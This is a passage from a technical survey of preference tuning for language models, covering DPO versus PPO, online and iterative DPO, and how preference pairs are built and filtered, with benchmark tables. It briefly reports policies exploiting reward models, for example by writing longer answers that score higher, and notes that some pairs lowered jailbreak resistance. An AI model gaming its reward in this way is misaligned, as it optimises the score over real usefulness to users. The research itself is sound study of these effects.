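The case for DPO is that PPO needs more memory, generates text throughout training, and is less stable, with many settings that can go wrong. One experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* shows that these settings can determine whether PPO makes a model better or worse. An SFT model based on Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of a set of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with small batches cut this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference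 model raised it to 44.4%.

### What the 2024 comparisons found

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed one part of the training recipe at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that Ai2 had built on Llama 2. The SFT model averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks.

| What changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference data: worst to best of 14 datasets, all with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
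| Algorithm: DPO to PPO, both on UltraFeedback | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| Reward model: 13 billion to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO: UltraFeedback alone to a mixture with more mathematics and code | 62.8 to 62.4 |

Data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO models were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

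PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset of Chatbot Arena votes. After training on it, the DPO model scored 67.3 on safety and the PPO model scored 79.4. After training on the other four datasets, the two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other. PPO therefore seems to have limited the damage from the Chatbot Arena data without having a general advantage in safety.

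PPO can also learn from prompts without labelled answers. When Ivison and colleagues ran it on the training questions of GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the score on the test rose from 46% to 62%. Developers would now check answers to such questions automatically. In a repeat of the experiments with Llama 3 8B, however, broadening the prompts with more mathematics and code lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9.

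*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found a larger advantage for PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers from Llama 2 7B models trained on HH-RLHF, PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. On a separate safety dataset, PPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to 99.5%, while DPO raised it to 55.4% from the same starting model.

Much of DPO's poor performance on the safety data came from a mismatch between the preference dataset and the SFT model, which had been trained on unrelated instructions. When the researchers trained the model on safe answers from the dataset before applying DPO, it reached 71.8% on safety. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised this to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. The last step made the model less helpful, because it could no longer learn from those pairs which of two acceptable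 answers was more useful. DPO nearly matched PPO on safety, but only after this careful preparation of the data.

Ai2 reached a different result while developing Tülu 3. It trained a reward model on a DPO preference mixture, then ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Ai2 hadn't tuned the reward model and said that more work might have raised PPO's score, but it chose DPO for preference tuning and kept PPO for RLVR.

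An earlier set of Tülu 3 trials shows how much the settings matter. Starting from an SFT model that scored 55.7, ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. Length-normalised DPO scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the learning rate, β and number of passes through the data. Ai2 tried more settings for length-normalised DPO than for PPO. A comparison with one or two runs of each method can easily reflect how well the researchers tuned each method rather than how good the algorithms are.

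These studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Tülu 3's preference data included answers from the model being trained, which may have removed much of the mismatch that hurt DPO on the safety data. Malik and colleagues' later PPO runs from the Tülu 3 SFT model also performed about as well as DPO when the reward model was suitable.

### Giving DPO fresh answers

A developer can keep making new pairs for DPO. In *iterative DPO*, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers. DPO trains on these pairs, and the improved policy generates the answers for the next round. *Online DPO* makes new pairs for every training step. Both methods use the ordinary DPO loss, so they help separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the algorithm.

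Dong and colleagues tested the iterative version on Llama 3 8B, using three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. Their SFT model won 10.2% of comparisons on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Offline DPO raised this to 22.5% and iterative DPO to 31.3%. On the first version of Arena-Hard, the three models scored 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1, respectively. The two DPO models performed similarly on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests. The reward model was trained on a broad mixture of public preference datasets, so the iterative model may have benefited from its scores as well as from fresher answers.

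Iterative DPO did not always match PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, it matched PPO on safety after two rounds, but its answers remained much less helpful. On programming problems, it scored below the SFT model at all three model sizes. The 34-billion-parameter version solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model and 44.4% for PPO. Software tests labelled the programming answers, so a poor reward model can't explain the low scores.

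Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the copy of the model that wrote the answers received the latest weights from the model being trained. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the copy was always up to date, and in semi-online DPO it lagged by a fixed number of steps. They trained separate models on mathematics, with answers checked automatically, and on real chatbot requests, with answers scored by a public reward model. The chat scores below use GPT-4o as the judge.

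| Method | New weights for the writer | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The offline pairs also contained the model's own answers, labelled by the same check or reward model, but training on them worked less well because they went out of date as the model changed. On MATH-500, moving from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the same move added 23.4 points, and the two online methods differed by 3.7. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with the judge used here, but online DPO scored higher on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when an older GPT-4 model was the judge.

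The answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, updating the answer-writing model every 100 steps scored 58.9, as good as any other schedule. Less frequent updates are useful because many machines can write answers in parallel between updates without waiting for the trainer. The same interval made training on chat unstable, though in that case the model went through its 1,000 prompts every 32 steps.

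These results come from one small model. Training on fresh answers also gave the model more chance to exploit the reward model. Its chat answers grew longer during online training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this effect by using a length-adjusted score to choose among saved versions of the model. Online DPO on chat alone also cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this drop, and the model scored 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

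### What else the reward model contributes

Iterative DPO beats offline DPO even when the reward model is trained only on the original pairs, so its labels add no new information about what people prefer. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested whether this is partly because a separate reward model learns preferences better than the policy does.

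The experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models, and prompts from HH-RLHF. A larger reward model replaced human judgments in labelling the data and scoring the results. With the same starting model and data, a separate reward model was better than a DPO policy at identifying the best and worst of several answers. The policy could also memorise labels that the researchers had flipped at random, while the reward model couldn't. A reward model adds only a small layer to the language model, so it has less freedom to fit errors. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues had offered a related explanation for RLHF's success, that judging answers is simpler to learn than writing them.

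Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model in DPO without generating new answers. Their method, DP3O, trains the reward model on the original pairs and uses its estimates to soften the labels on those pairs. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 69% chance of winning, training aims for a probability closer to 69% than to 100%.

Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% against the SFT model's answers and the dataset's chosen answers, compared with 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO. Using the reward model's estimates alone closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Fresh answers are the most likely source of the rest, though the experiment didn't measure their effect separately. DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 and iterative DPO 2.67.

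This fits with the larger effect that Lanchantin and colleagues found from fresh answers. In their experiments, the reward model also labelled the offline pairs, so every method shared whatever advantage it offered. When only RLHF uses a reward model, the comparison mixes the advantage of the reward model with that of fresh answers.

Iterative DPO is also more vulnerable to a bad reward model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels, offline DPO's average win rate fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO's fell to 11.3%. Each round had trained the policy on the reward model's mistakes. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still had the higher win rate, 54.4% to offline DPO's 49.1%.

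### Results from 2026

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report for a fully open Swiss model family, compares several ways to continue training the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model. In online DPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt (12 when online DPO followed RLVR), and a judge chose among them.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF (several turns) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
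| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO gained 5.9 points on IFEval, while offline DPO gained nothing. A 2.4-point difference between single runs could easily be chance, but 5.9 is well beyond that. Online DPO also matched reinforcement learning that used programs to check whether answers followed the instructions, even though its judge had no such programs. The offline answers came from a fixed dataset, so their quality, as well as their age, may have affected the result.

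The developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model differently because online DPO alone made its answers short and brittle. They ran offline DPO first, then online DPO. The two stages lengthened the average answer from 253 to 495 tokens and raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, with little change on tests of following exact instructions. Offline pairs may therefore still help a policy reach the point where its own answers are worth training on.

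Training on fresh answers can also make results worse. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, used a Skywork reward model for both offline and online DPO. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over its baseline and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied much more during training. *CroCo* attributes this to the reward model's biases, which the policy can keep adapting to in online training. Offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set. The gains were small either way, so the result is more a warning about trusting an outside reward model than strong evidence for offline training.

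A policy also has to write some good answers before it can learn from them. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a relative of GRPO scored 32.45% on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly below the best offline methods, while using 46 times as much compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced enough correct solutions to learn from, and the same method raised its score to 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT. This was the largest gain of any method at that size.

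### The last stage of Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how an Amazon team used RLHF at a much larger scale. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight base model that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. They began with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction-following. They then trained the model to work as an agent in three further stages, and finished with RLHF.

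The team put RLHF last because a reward model for open-ended answers is easier to exploit than a software test or a known solution. Putting it last limits how long the policy trains against a score it can exploit. Instruction-following also used a language model as a judge, but it came early because the policy was already close to doing the task well, which left little room to exploit the judge. Later stages can still undo what the model learned earlier, since every stage changes the same parameters. The team based the order partly on earlier experiments and didn't show that it was the best one.

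RLHF was used because answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage had specifically checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content.

Chang and colleagues used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They took prompts from three public preference datasets, discarded examples with empty or broken answers, and scored the remaining pairs. Scores from different datasets have no common zero point, so only the gaps within each row are meaningful.

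| Dataset | Examples left | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Mean length of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 tokens |

Trials with three kinds of prompts went badly. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. With HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse, because the reward model was poor at scoring answers to the dataset's more complex requests. Prompts with detailed constraints or agent tasks were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met the requirements.

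The team chose the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts. The run did not use the dataset's labels or answers, so complaints about its weak labels did not apply. The policy wrote its own answers, the reward model scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. The dataset's prompts have also been criticized as simple, but simple requests may have helped by limiting the reward model to answers it could score reliably. A length penalty lowered positive scores for overlong answers and left negative scores unchanged.

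On Arena-Hard v2, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored moved by no more than 1.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, and the opponent was a GPT-4 model from March 2023, so the win rates aren't comparable with scores against the stronger o3-mini.

The test wasn't entirely separate from training, either. Every five steps, the team recorded the reward model's score on the Arena-Hard v2 prompts, and it released the version from step 29. If those scores influenced when the team stopped training, the gains could be somewhat larger than on prompts it had never monitored. But the final win rates came from a different judge, so it is less likely that the policy had merely learned to get high scores from the Skywork model.

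Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers, but they did not compare the two methods. Online DPO would also have applied the reward to the policy's own answers. Their results show that a public reward model and old prompts can improve a strong open model, but not that GRPO was the better way to use them. Even after its gain in creative writing, Rufus-Air scored below the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant, which reached 60.3% with the same test set-up. The team had not tried a reward model designed for style.

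## What makes a good preference pair?

Ai2 made the preference data for OLMo 2 with a method borrowed from UltraFeedback, in which a judge model scores several answers to each prompt. While developing Olmo 3, the team replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge and collected answers from newer models, but the new pairs were no better than the old ones. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, an early 7-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks. DPO raised that average to 55.5 with the OLMo 2 pairs and 55.4 with the new ones.

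The two averages hide large differences on individual tests. The model trained on the new pairs scored 47.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.2 for the old pairs, but it scored lower on six of the other eight tests. Ai2 had replaced AlpacaEval's usual judge with GPT-4.1, the model that labelled the new pairs, so some of that gain may come from training and judging with the same model's preferences.

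Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the answers had become too good. Most of the newer models were strong, so the chosen and rejected answers often differed little, and the label on such a pair provides almost no information.

### Learning from weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed that the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, matters more than the quality of either one. Suppose the chosen answer is better than the rejected one but no better than what the model can already write. Imitating it would not help, but according to the hypothesis, preference tuning on the pair can still teach the model to write better answers than the chosen one.

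One experiment replaced quality with the number of bold section headings, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before further training, 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings, and 81.1 after DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned from the original pairs to write more headings but not how many to write, so it turned nearly every word into a heading.

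Another experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the chosen answers and a smaller 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, so the chosen answers were no better than what the 8B model could already produce. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, but reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2, as expected under the hypothesis.

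The most practical test used Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues kept its SFT model and prompts, but dropped the strong models that wrote answers and the GPT-4o judge. Instead, they had a small model write every chosen answer and the next smaller model in the same family write every rejected one, without comparing the answers.

| Preference pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
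|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Many models, most of them stronger | 63.0 |

The best of these cheap datasets matched the original. It saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees, and generating its answers took about 6% as much computation. The same recipe matched OLMo 2's preference data when Geng and colleagues applied it to the OLMo 2 7B SFT model, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

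However, the 3B Qwen model was weak only on average. On MATH it scored 63.1, twice the Tülu model's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 could simply come from training on answers from a model that was better at math. IFEval gives clearer evidence, because Qwen scored 64.0 there, below Tülu's 71.3, and Tülu still reached 78.6 after training on Qwen's answers.

### How large the gap needs to be

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always treating the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The Tülu model improved more as the average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers widened, but the gains levelled off beyond about 0.55 points. Tülu 3's original data fell on the same curve.

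The chosen answers still had to be reasonably good. With the 1.5B model as the writer, the student gained less than expected from the gap. Once the writer was about as good as the student, a better writer added little. SFT helped only when the writer was stronger than the student, and the student gained less from SFT on the 72B model's answers than from DPO with the 3B model's. But the Tülu model had already been through SFT on strong answers, which may have left less for further SFT to add.

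Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than it had been before DPO. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or 14B model. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does more harm when both answers are far better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

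### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler model, a linear classifier that answers yes or no. The classifier is defined by a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Two teachers label each example, and training makes the student classifier more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, these effects cancel, so the student learns only from examples where they disagree.

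On average, each update moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The better teacher lies closer to the truth, so the difference points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. But it also contains the teachers' errors. The student starts to improve if:

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × E

Here α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the truth. E measures how closely the errors in the update line up with errors the student already has. In a space with many dimensions, two random errors are nearly perpendicular, so E is usually close to zero. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

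The theorem guarantees only a small improvement. In this example, if all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, then falls towards 57% with further training, below both teachers. The proof therefore shows that the effect is possible, but doesn't explain the much larger gains in language models. Its assumptions about the errors may also be too favorable, since language models learn from much of the same text and probably share more mistakes than random classifiers would.

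### How Ai2 built the pairs for Olmo 3

Ai2 applied the idea throughout Olmo 3's preference data, which it published as Dolci. The simplest pairs were labeled by model size, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The preference data for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, contained only these pairs because there were too few open reasoning models to produce a varied pool of answers for a judge. Ai2 filtered out chosen answers that covered unsuitable topics or mentioned the model's identity, but it did not filter the rejected answers, since their mistakes might add useful contrast.

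For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, Ai2 also improved its judged pairs. Four models still answered each prompt and GPT-4.1 scored the answers, but exactly two of the four models now came from a list of weaker ones. A random draw would have included at least two weak models only about a third of the time. The lowest-scoring answer always became the rejected one. If four explanations of the moon landing scored 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 2, the older method might have rejected the 4.5, but the new one would reject the 2. Ai2 also tried GPT-5 as the judge, but GPT-4.1 gave better results in early experiments.

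Another 10,000 prompts were synthetic conversations. A language model wrote follow-up requests to an existing prompt for some, and related questions or paraphrases as the earlier turns for others. The two versions of a conversation differed only in the last answer, so that the label applied to that answer alone. One version's last answer came from GPT-4o and the other's from GPT-3.5, or one came from the large Qwen model and the other from the small one.

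The following scores come from the early 7-billion-parameter model. BBH, or BIG-Bench Hard, is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference pairs | Average of nine tests | BBH | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and answer-writers | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
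| The same, with weak models included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Size-based pairs | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Size-based and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Making the rejected answers worse raised the score from training on judged pairs by 2.0 points. The size-based pairs helped most in mathematics but lowered the IFEval score, and adding judged pairs recovered nearly all of that loss. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other. How much the combination helps is less certain, because BBH accounts for more than two-thirds of its improvement over size-based pairs alone. Without BBH, the combination averages 59.5 and the size-based pairs average 58.6.

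A model's high benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee that its answers are worth imitating. Olmo 3 Think's early SFT model averaged 70.3, and Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen answers, averaged 83.2. Further SFT on those answers lowered the early model's average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, with the 0.6B model's answers as the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from.

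### When more pairs make the model worse

Ai2 varied the number of size-based pairs and found that scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Adding more pairs either didn't help or lowered those scores, but scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest were still rising at that point. Because no single number of pairs was best for every test, the team tuned it along with the learning rate. The final 7-billion-parameter runs used 260,000 pairs for Instruct and 150,000 for Think.

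The extra pairs can cause harm even if they are as good as the first ones. Developers normally go through preference data once, so a larger dataset means more updates, and each update moves the policy further in the direction of the same contrast. In both the heading experiment and the linear classifier, moving in a useful direction became harmful when training went too far.

Adding prompts on a subject doesn't reliably improve a model at that subject either. Ai2 compared its basic mixture of 100,000 prompts with one in which half the prompts were about code. With the second mixture, the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ fell from 68.5 to 51.7, although the score on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, rose slightly, from 17.0 to 18.0. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the subject of a prompt doesn't determine how the two answers differ. For example, both answers may contain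 working programs, and the chosen one may only explain its program at greater length. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs like this in a public coding dataset.

That explanation is plausible, but Ai2's coding scores are too erratic to confirm it. HumanEval+ also fell to 51.0 when the team removed the safety prompts and to 38.6 when it removed a miscellaneous group, so something other than the amount of code in the mixture was affecting the score.

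### Length as an accidental preference

If chosen answers are usually longer, a model can learn to write at length without learning whatever made those answers better. The chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of Ai2's size-based pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. Ai2 therefore removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens, but did not apply this filter to other subjects.

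This filter produced the concise models that Ai2's testers had preferred despite their lower mathematics scores. The 7-billion-parameter one went on to do better in reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this was because it used fewer words, so it could fit more useful work within that stage's limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. The concise model's scores also rose more steadily, while the wordier model tended to become unstable or deteriorate earlier.

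But larger models don't always produce the longer answers. In all three of Geng and colleagues' cheap datasets, the rejected answers were longer on average, probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. When the team relabelled its best dataset with GPT-4o, the resulting model wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on size labels, so in this case GPT-4o's labels introduced more length bias than the size labels did.

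### How many labels are wrong

Djuhera and colleagues audited five open DPO datasets: Tülu 3's preference data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, ORPO (a mixture named after the training method) and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate each prompt's quality and difficulty, and a separate reward model to score both answers.

In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a broken program is easy to recognise. Disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since reward models make mistakes too and some pairs are nearly tied. Most of HelpSteer's score differences were close to zero, and it helped least among the general datasets. A Llama 3.1 8B model that averaged 50.1 after SFT rose to 50.4 with HelpSteer and to 54.0 with Tülu 3's pairs. HelpSteer is also much smaller,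 so the small score differences may not be the only reason.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a cleaner mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts in which the chosen answer scored reasonably well and had a higher reward than the rejected one. A model trained on the remaining 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2, barely better than with Tülu 3's data. It did worse on instruction-following and code because the filters had removed too many useful examples of those tasks. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs that mostly asked for information or reasoning. This raised the average to 56.0 with a dataset 30% smaller than Tülu 3's.

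The researchers adjusted the mixture after seeing where it did badly on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the final score. But UltraMix also beat Tülu 3's data on all seven other models they tried, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Cleaning labels seems to help, as long as it doesn't also remove whole kinds of task.

### Choosing the pairs a model finds difficult

Other work appears to recommend small gaps. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use DPO's implicit score for an answer, which reflects how much more likely the answer has become during training. They score both answers in each pair with a model that has already been through preference tuning, and subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. Then they train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest results.

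The argument for this is that DPO makes larger updates on pairs the model doesn't yet separate well. The argument applies only loosely here, because the gap is measured with a different model from the student being trained. The student starts out identical to its reference model, so its gap is zero for every pair at the start of training.

Training the Tülu 3 SFT model on the selected tenth of Skywork's 77,000 pairs gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 20.6, compared with 18.1 for the full set. But a random tenth scored 19.6, so more than half of that gain came from using less data. On UltraFeedback, the selected tenth and the full set both scored 18.4. Across four datasets, the selected tenth beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Differences that small could easily be due to chance in single runs of AlpacaEval, though all four favored selection.

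Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first select pairs with negative gaps, where the aligned model contradicts the label. Some of these are hard cases that the model gets wrong, and others are probably mislabelled.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats the same kind of contradiction as a sign of error. It starts with ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's gap, measured under the model being trained, with a running average. A gap well above the average counts as support for the label, and training proceeds as usual. A gap well below it counts as evidence that the label is backwards, so the method shifts weight to a loss that favors the rejected answer. If the gap is close to the average, some of the weight goes to a loss that discourages any strong preference. Each pair receives a blend of the three treatments, and the correction is stronger when one clearly dominates.

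Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, PLC-DPO's answers beat ordinary DPO's 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next best method. The results varied widely, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO won only 42.5% of comparisons on MT-Bench. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a larger Qwen model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO won 56.75% and an earlier method called ROPO won 56.5%. PLC-DPO also lets a model override its own training data, which could entrench a mistake it already makes. Cho and colleagues tested for this and report that the corrections stayed stable.

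### Are these findings in conflict?

The four groups use the word "gap", or something like it, for different measurements.

| Work | What the gap measures | Which pairs the work favours |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Average difference in GPT-4o's quality scores | Datasets with a gap of about 0.55 or more |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Difference in a reward model's scores | Pairs whose chosen answer scores higher |
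| Qi and colleagues | How far an already tuned model separates the answers | Pairs with the smallest gaps |
| Cho and colleagues | How far the model in training separates them | Pairs with large positive gaps, with others corrected |

A pair can have a large contrast in quality and still be difficult if the gap in the model's probabilities is small. Suppose two explanations of the moon landing differ only in the date, and one date is wrong. A judge who checks the facts will see a clear difference. A model that hasn't learned to favor the correct date may have raised or lowered the probability of both explanations by the same amount. The label is then reliable, and the model can still learn from it.

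The methods conflict mainly over pairs where a model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Qi and colleagues would train on these pairs first, Djuhera and colleagues would delete them if their own reward model scored them that way, and Cho and colleagues would often train on them with the labels swapped. The right choice depends on how often the labels are wrong. Such a pair usually contains something the model has yet to learn if the dataset is clean, but often has a bad label if the dataset is noisy. UltraFeedback fits this pattern, since a reward model scored the rejected response higher in at least a fifth of its pairs, and selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps brought no gain over the full set. Scores from one test can't establish the pattern, however, and a developer who picks difficult pairs would be wise to check some of the labels by hand.

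### What a label based on size means

The label in a size-based pair is a guess that the larger model gave the better answer, since nobody has compared the two. GPT-4o's labels matched that guess for 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone. Labels that are right only on average can evidently be good enough, as in the linear classifier, where the worse teacher is sometimes right when the better one is wrong.

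Human and AI judgements still enter these data indirectly, because Alibaba trained its Qwen models to be helpful assistants and the pairs pass on whatever the larger model learned better than the smaller one. Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs and found no single difference common to all of them. In some, only the larger model had the right answer. In others, it gave more detail or showed its reasoning where the smaller model gave only a result. A reader who wanted a short reply might have preferred the smaller model's answer, but the label doesn't depend on what the reader wants.

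Random errors in the labels partly cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent error trains the model towards the wrong behaviour. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, the 3B Qwen model averaged 57.6 and the 1.5B model 71.1. Always choosing the larger model's answer may therefore favour less resistant behaviour. After training on these pairs, the Tülu model's average on the tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's judged pairs also lowered it, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts common to both datasets caused much of the decline.

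## How much does preference tuning add, and do current open models still use it?

In May 2023, before open developers had a working recipe for preference tuning, Zhou, Liu and colleagues on a Meta-led team argued in *LIMA* that a model needs very little post-training of any kind. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference data. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and as equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. The team concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format of an assistant's answers.

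Zephyr and Tülu 2 gave early evidence that training on comparisons improves a model beyond training on examples alone. After SFT and DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr outscored Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench. Zephyr also started from a newer base model, so the difference can't all be due to DPO. A year later, Ai2 noted that both Zephyr and Tülu 2 did well on chat tests such as AlpacaEval but lagged in mathematics and in following exact instructions. Zhou and colleagues might have expected that pattern. The judge models that score chat tests respond to style, so a higher score doesn't show that a model can do anything new.

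### Tülu 3 after each stage

Tülu 3 provides better evidence because Ai2 released the model after every stage and tested it on much more than chat. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| Benchmark | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
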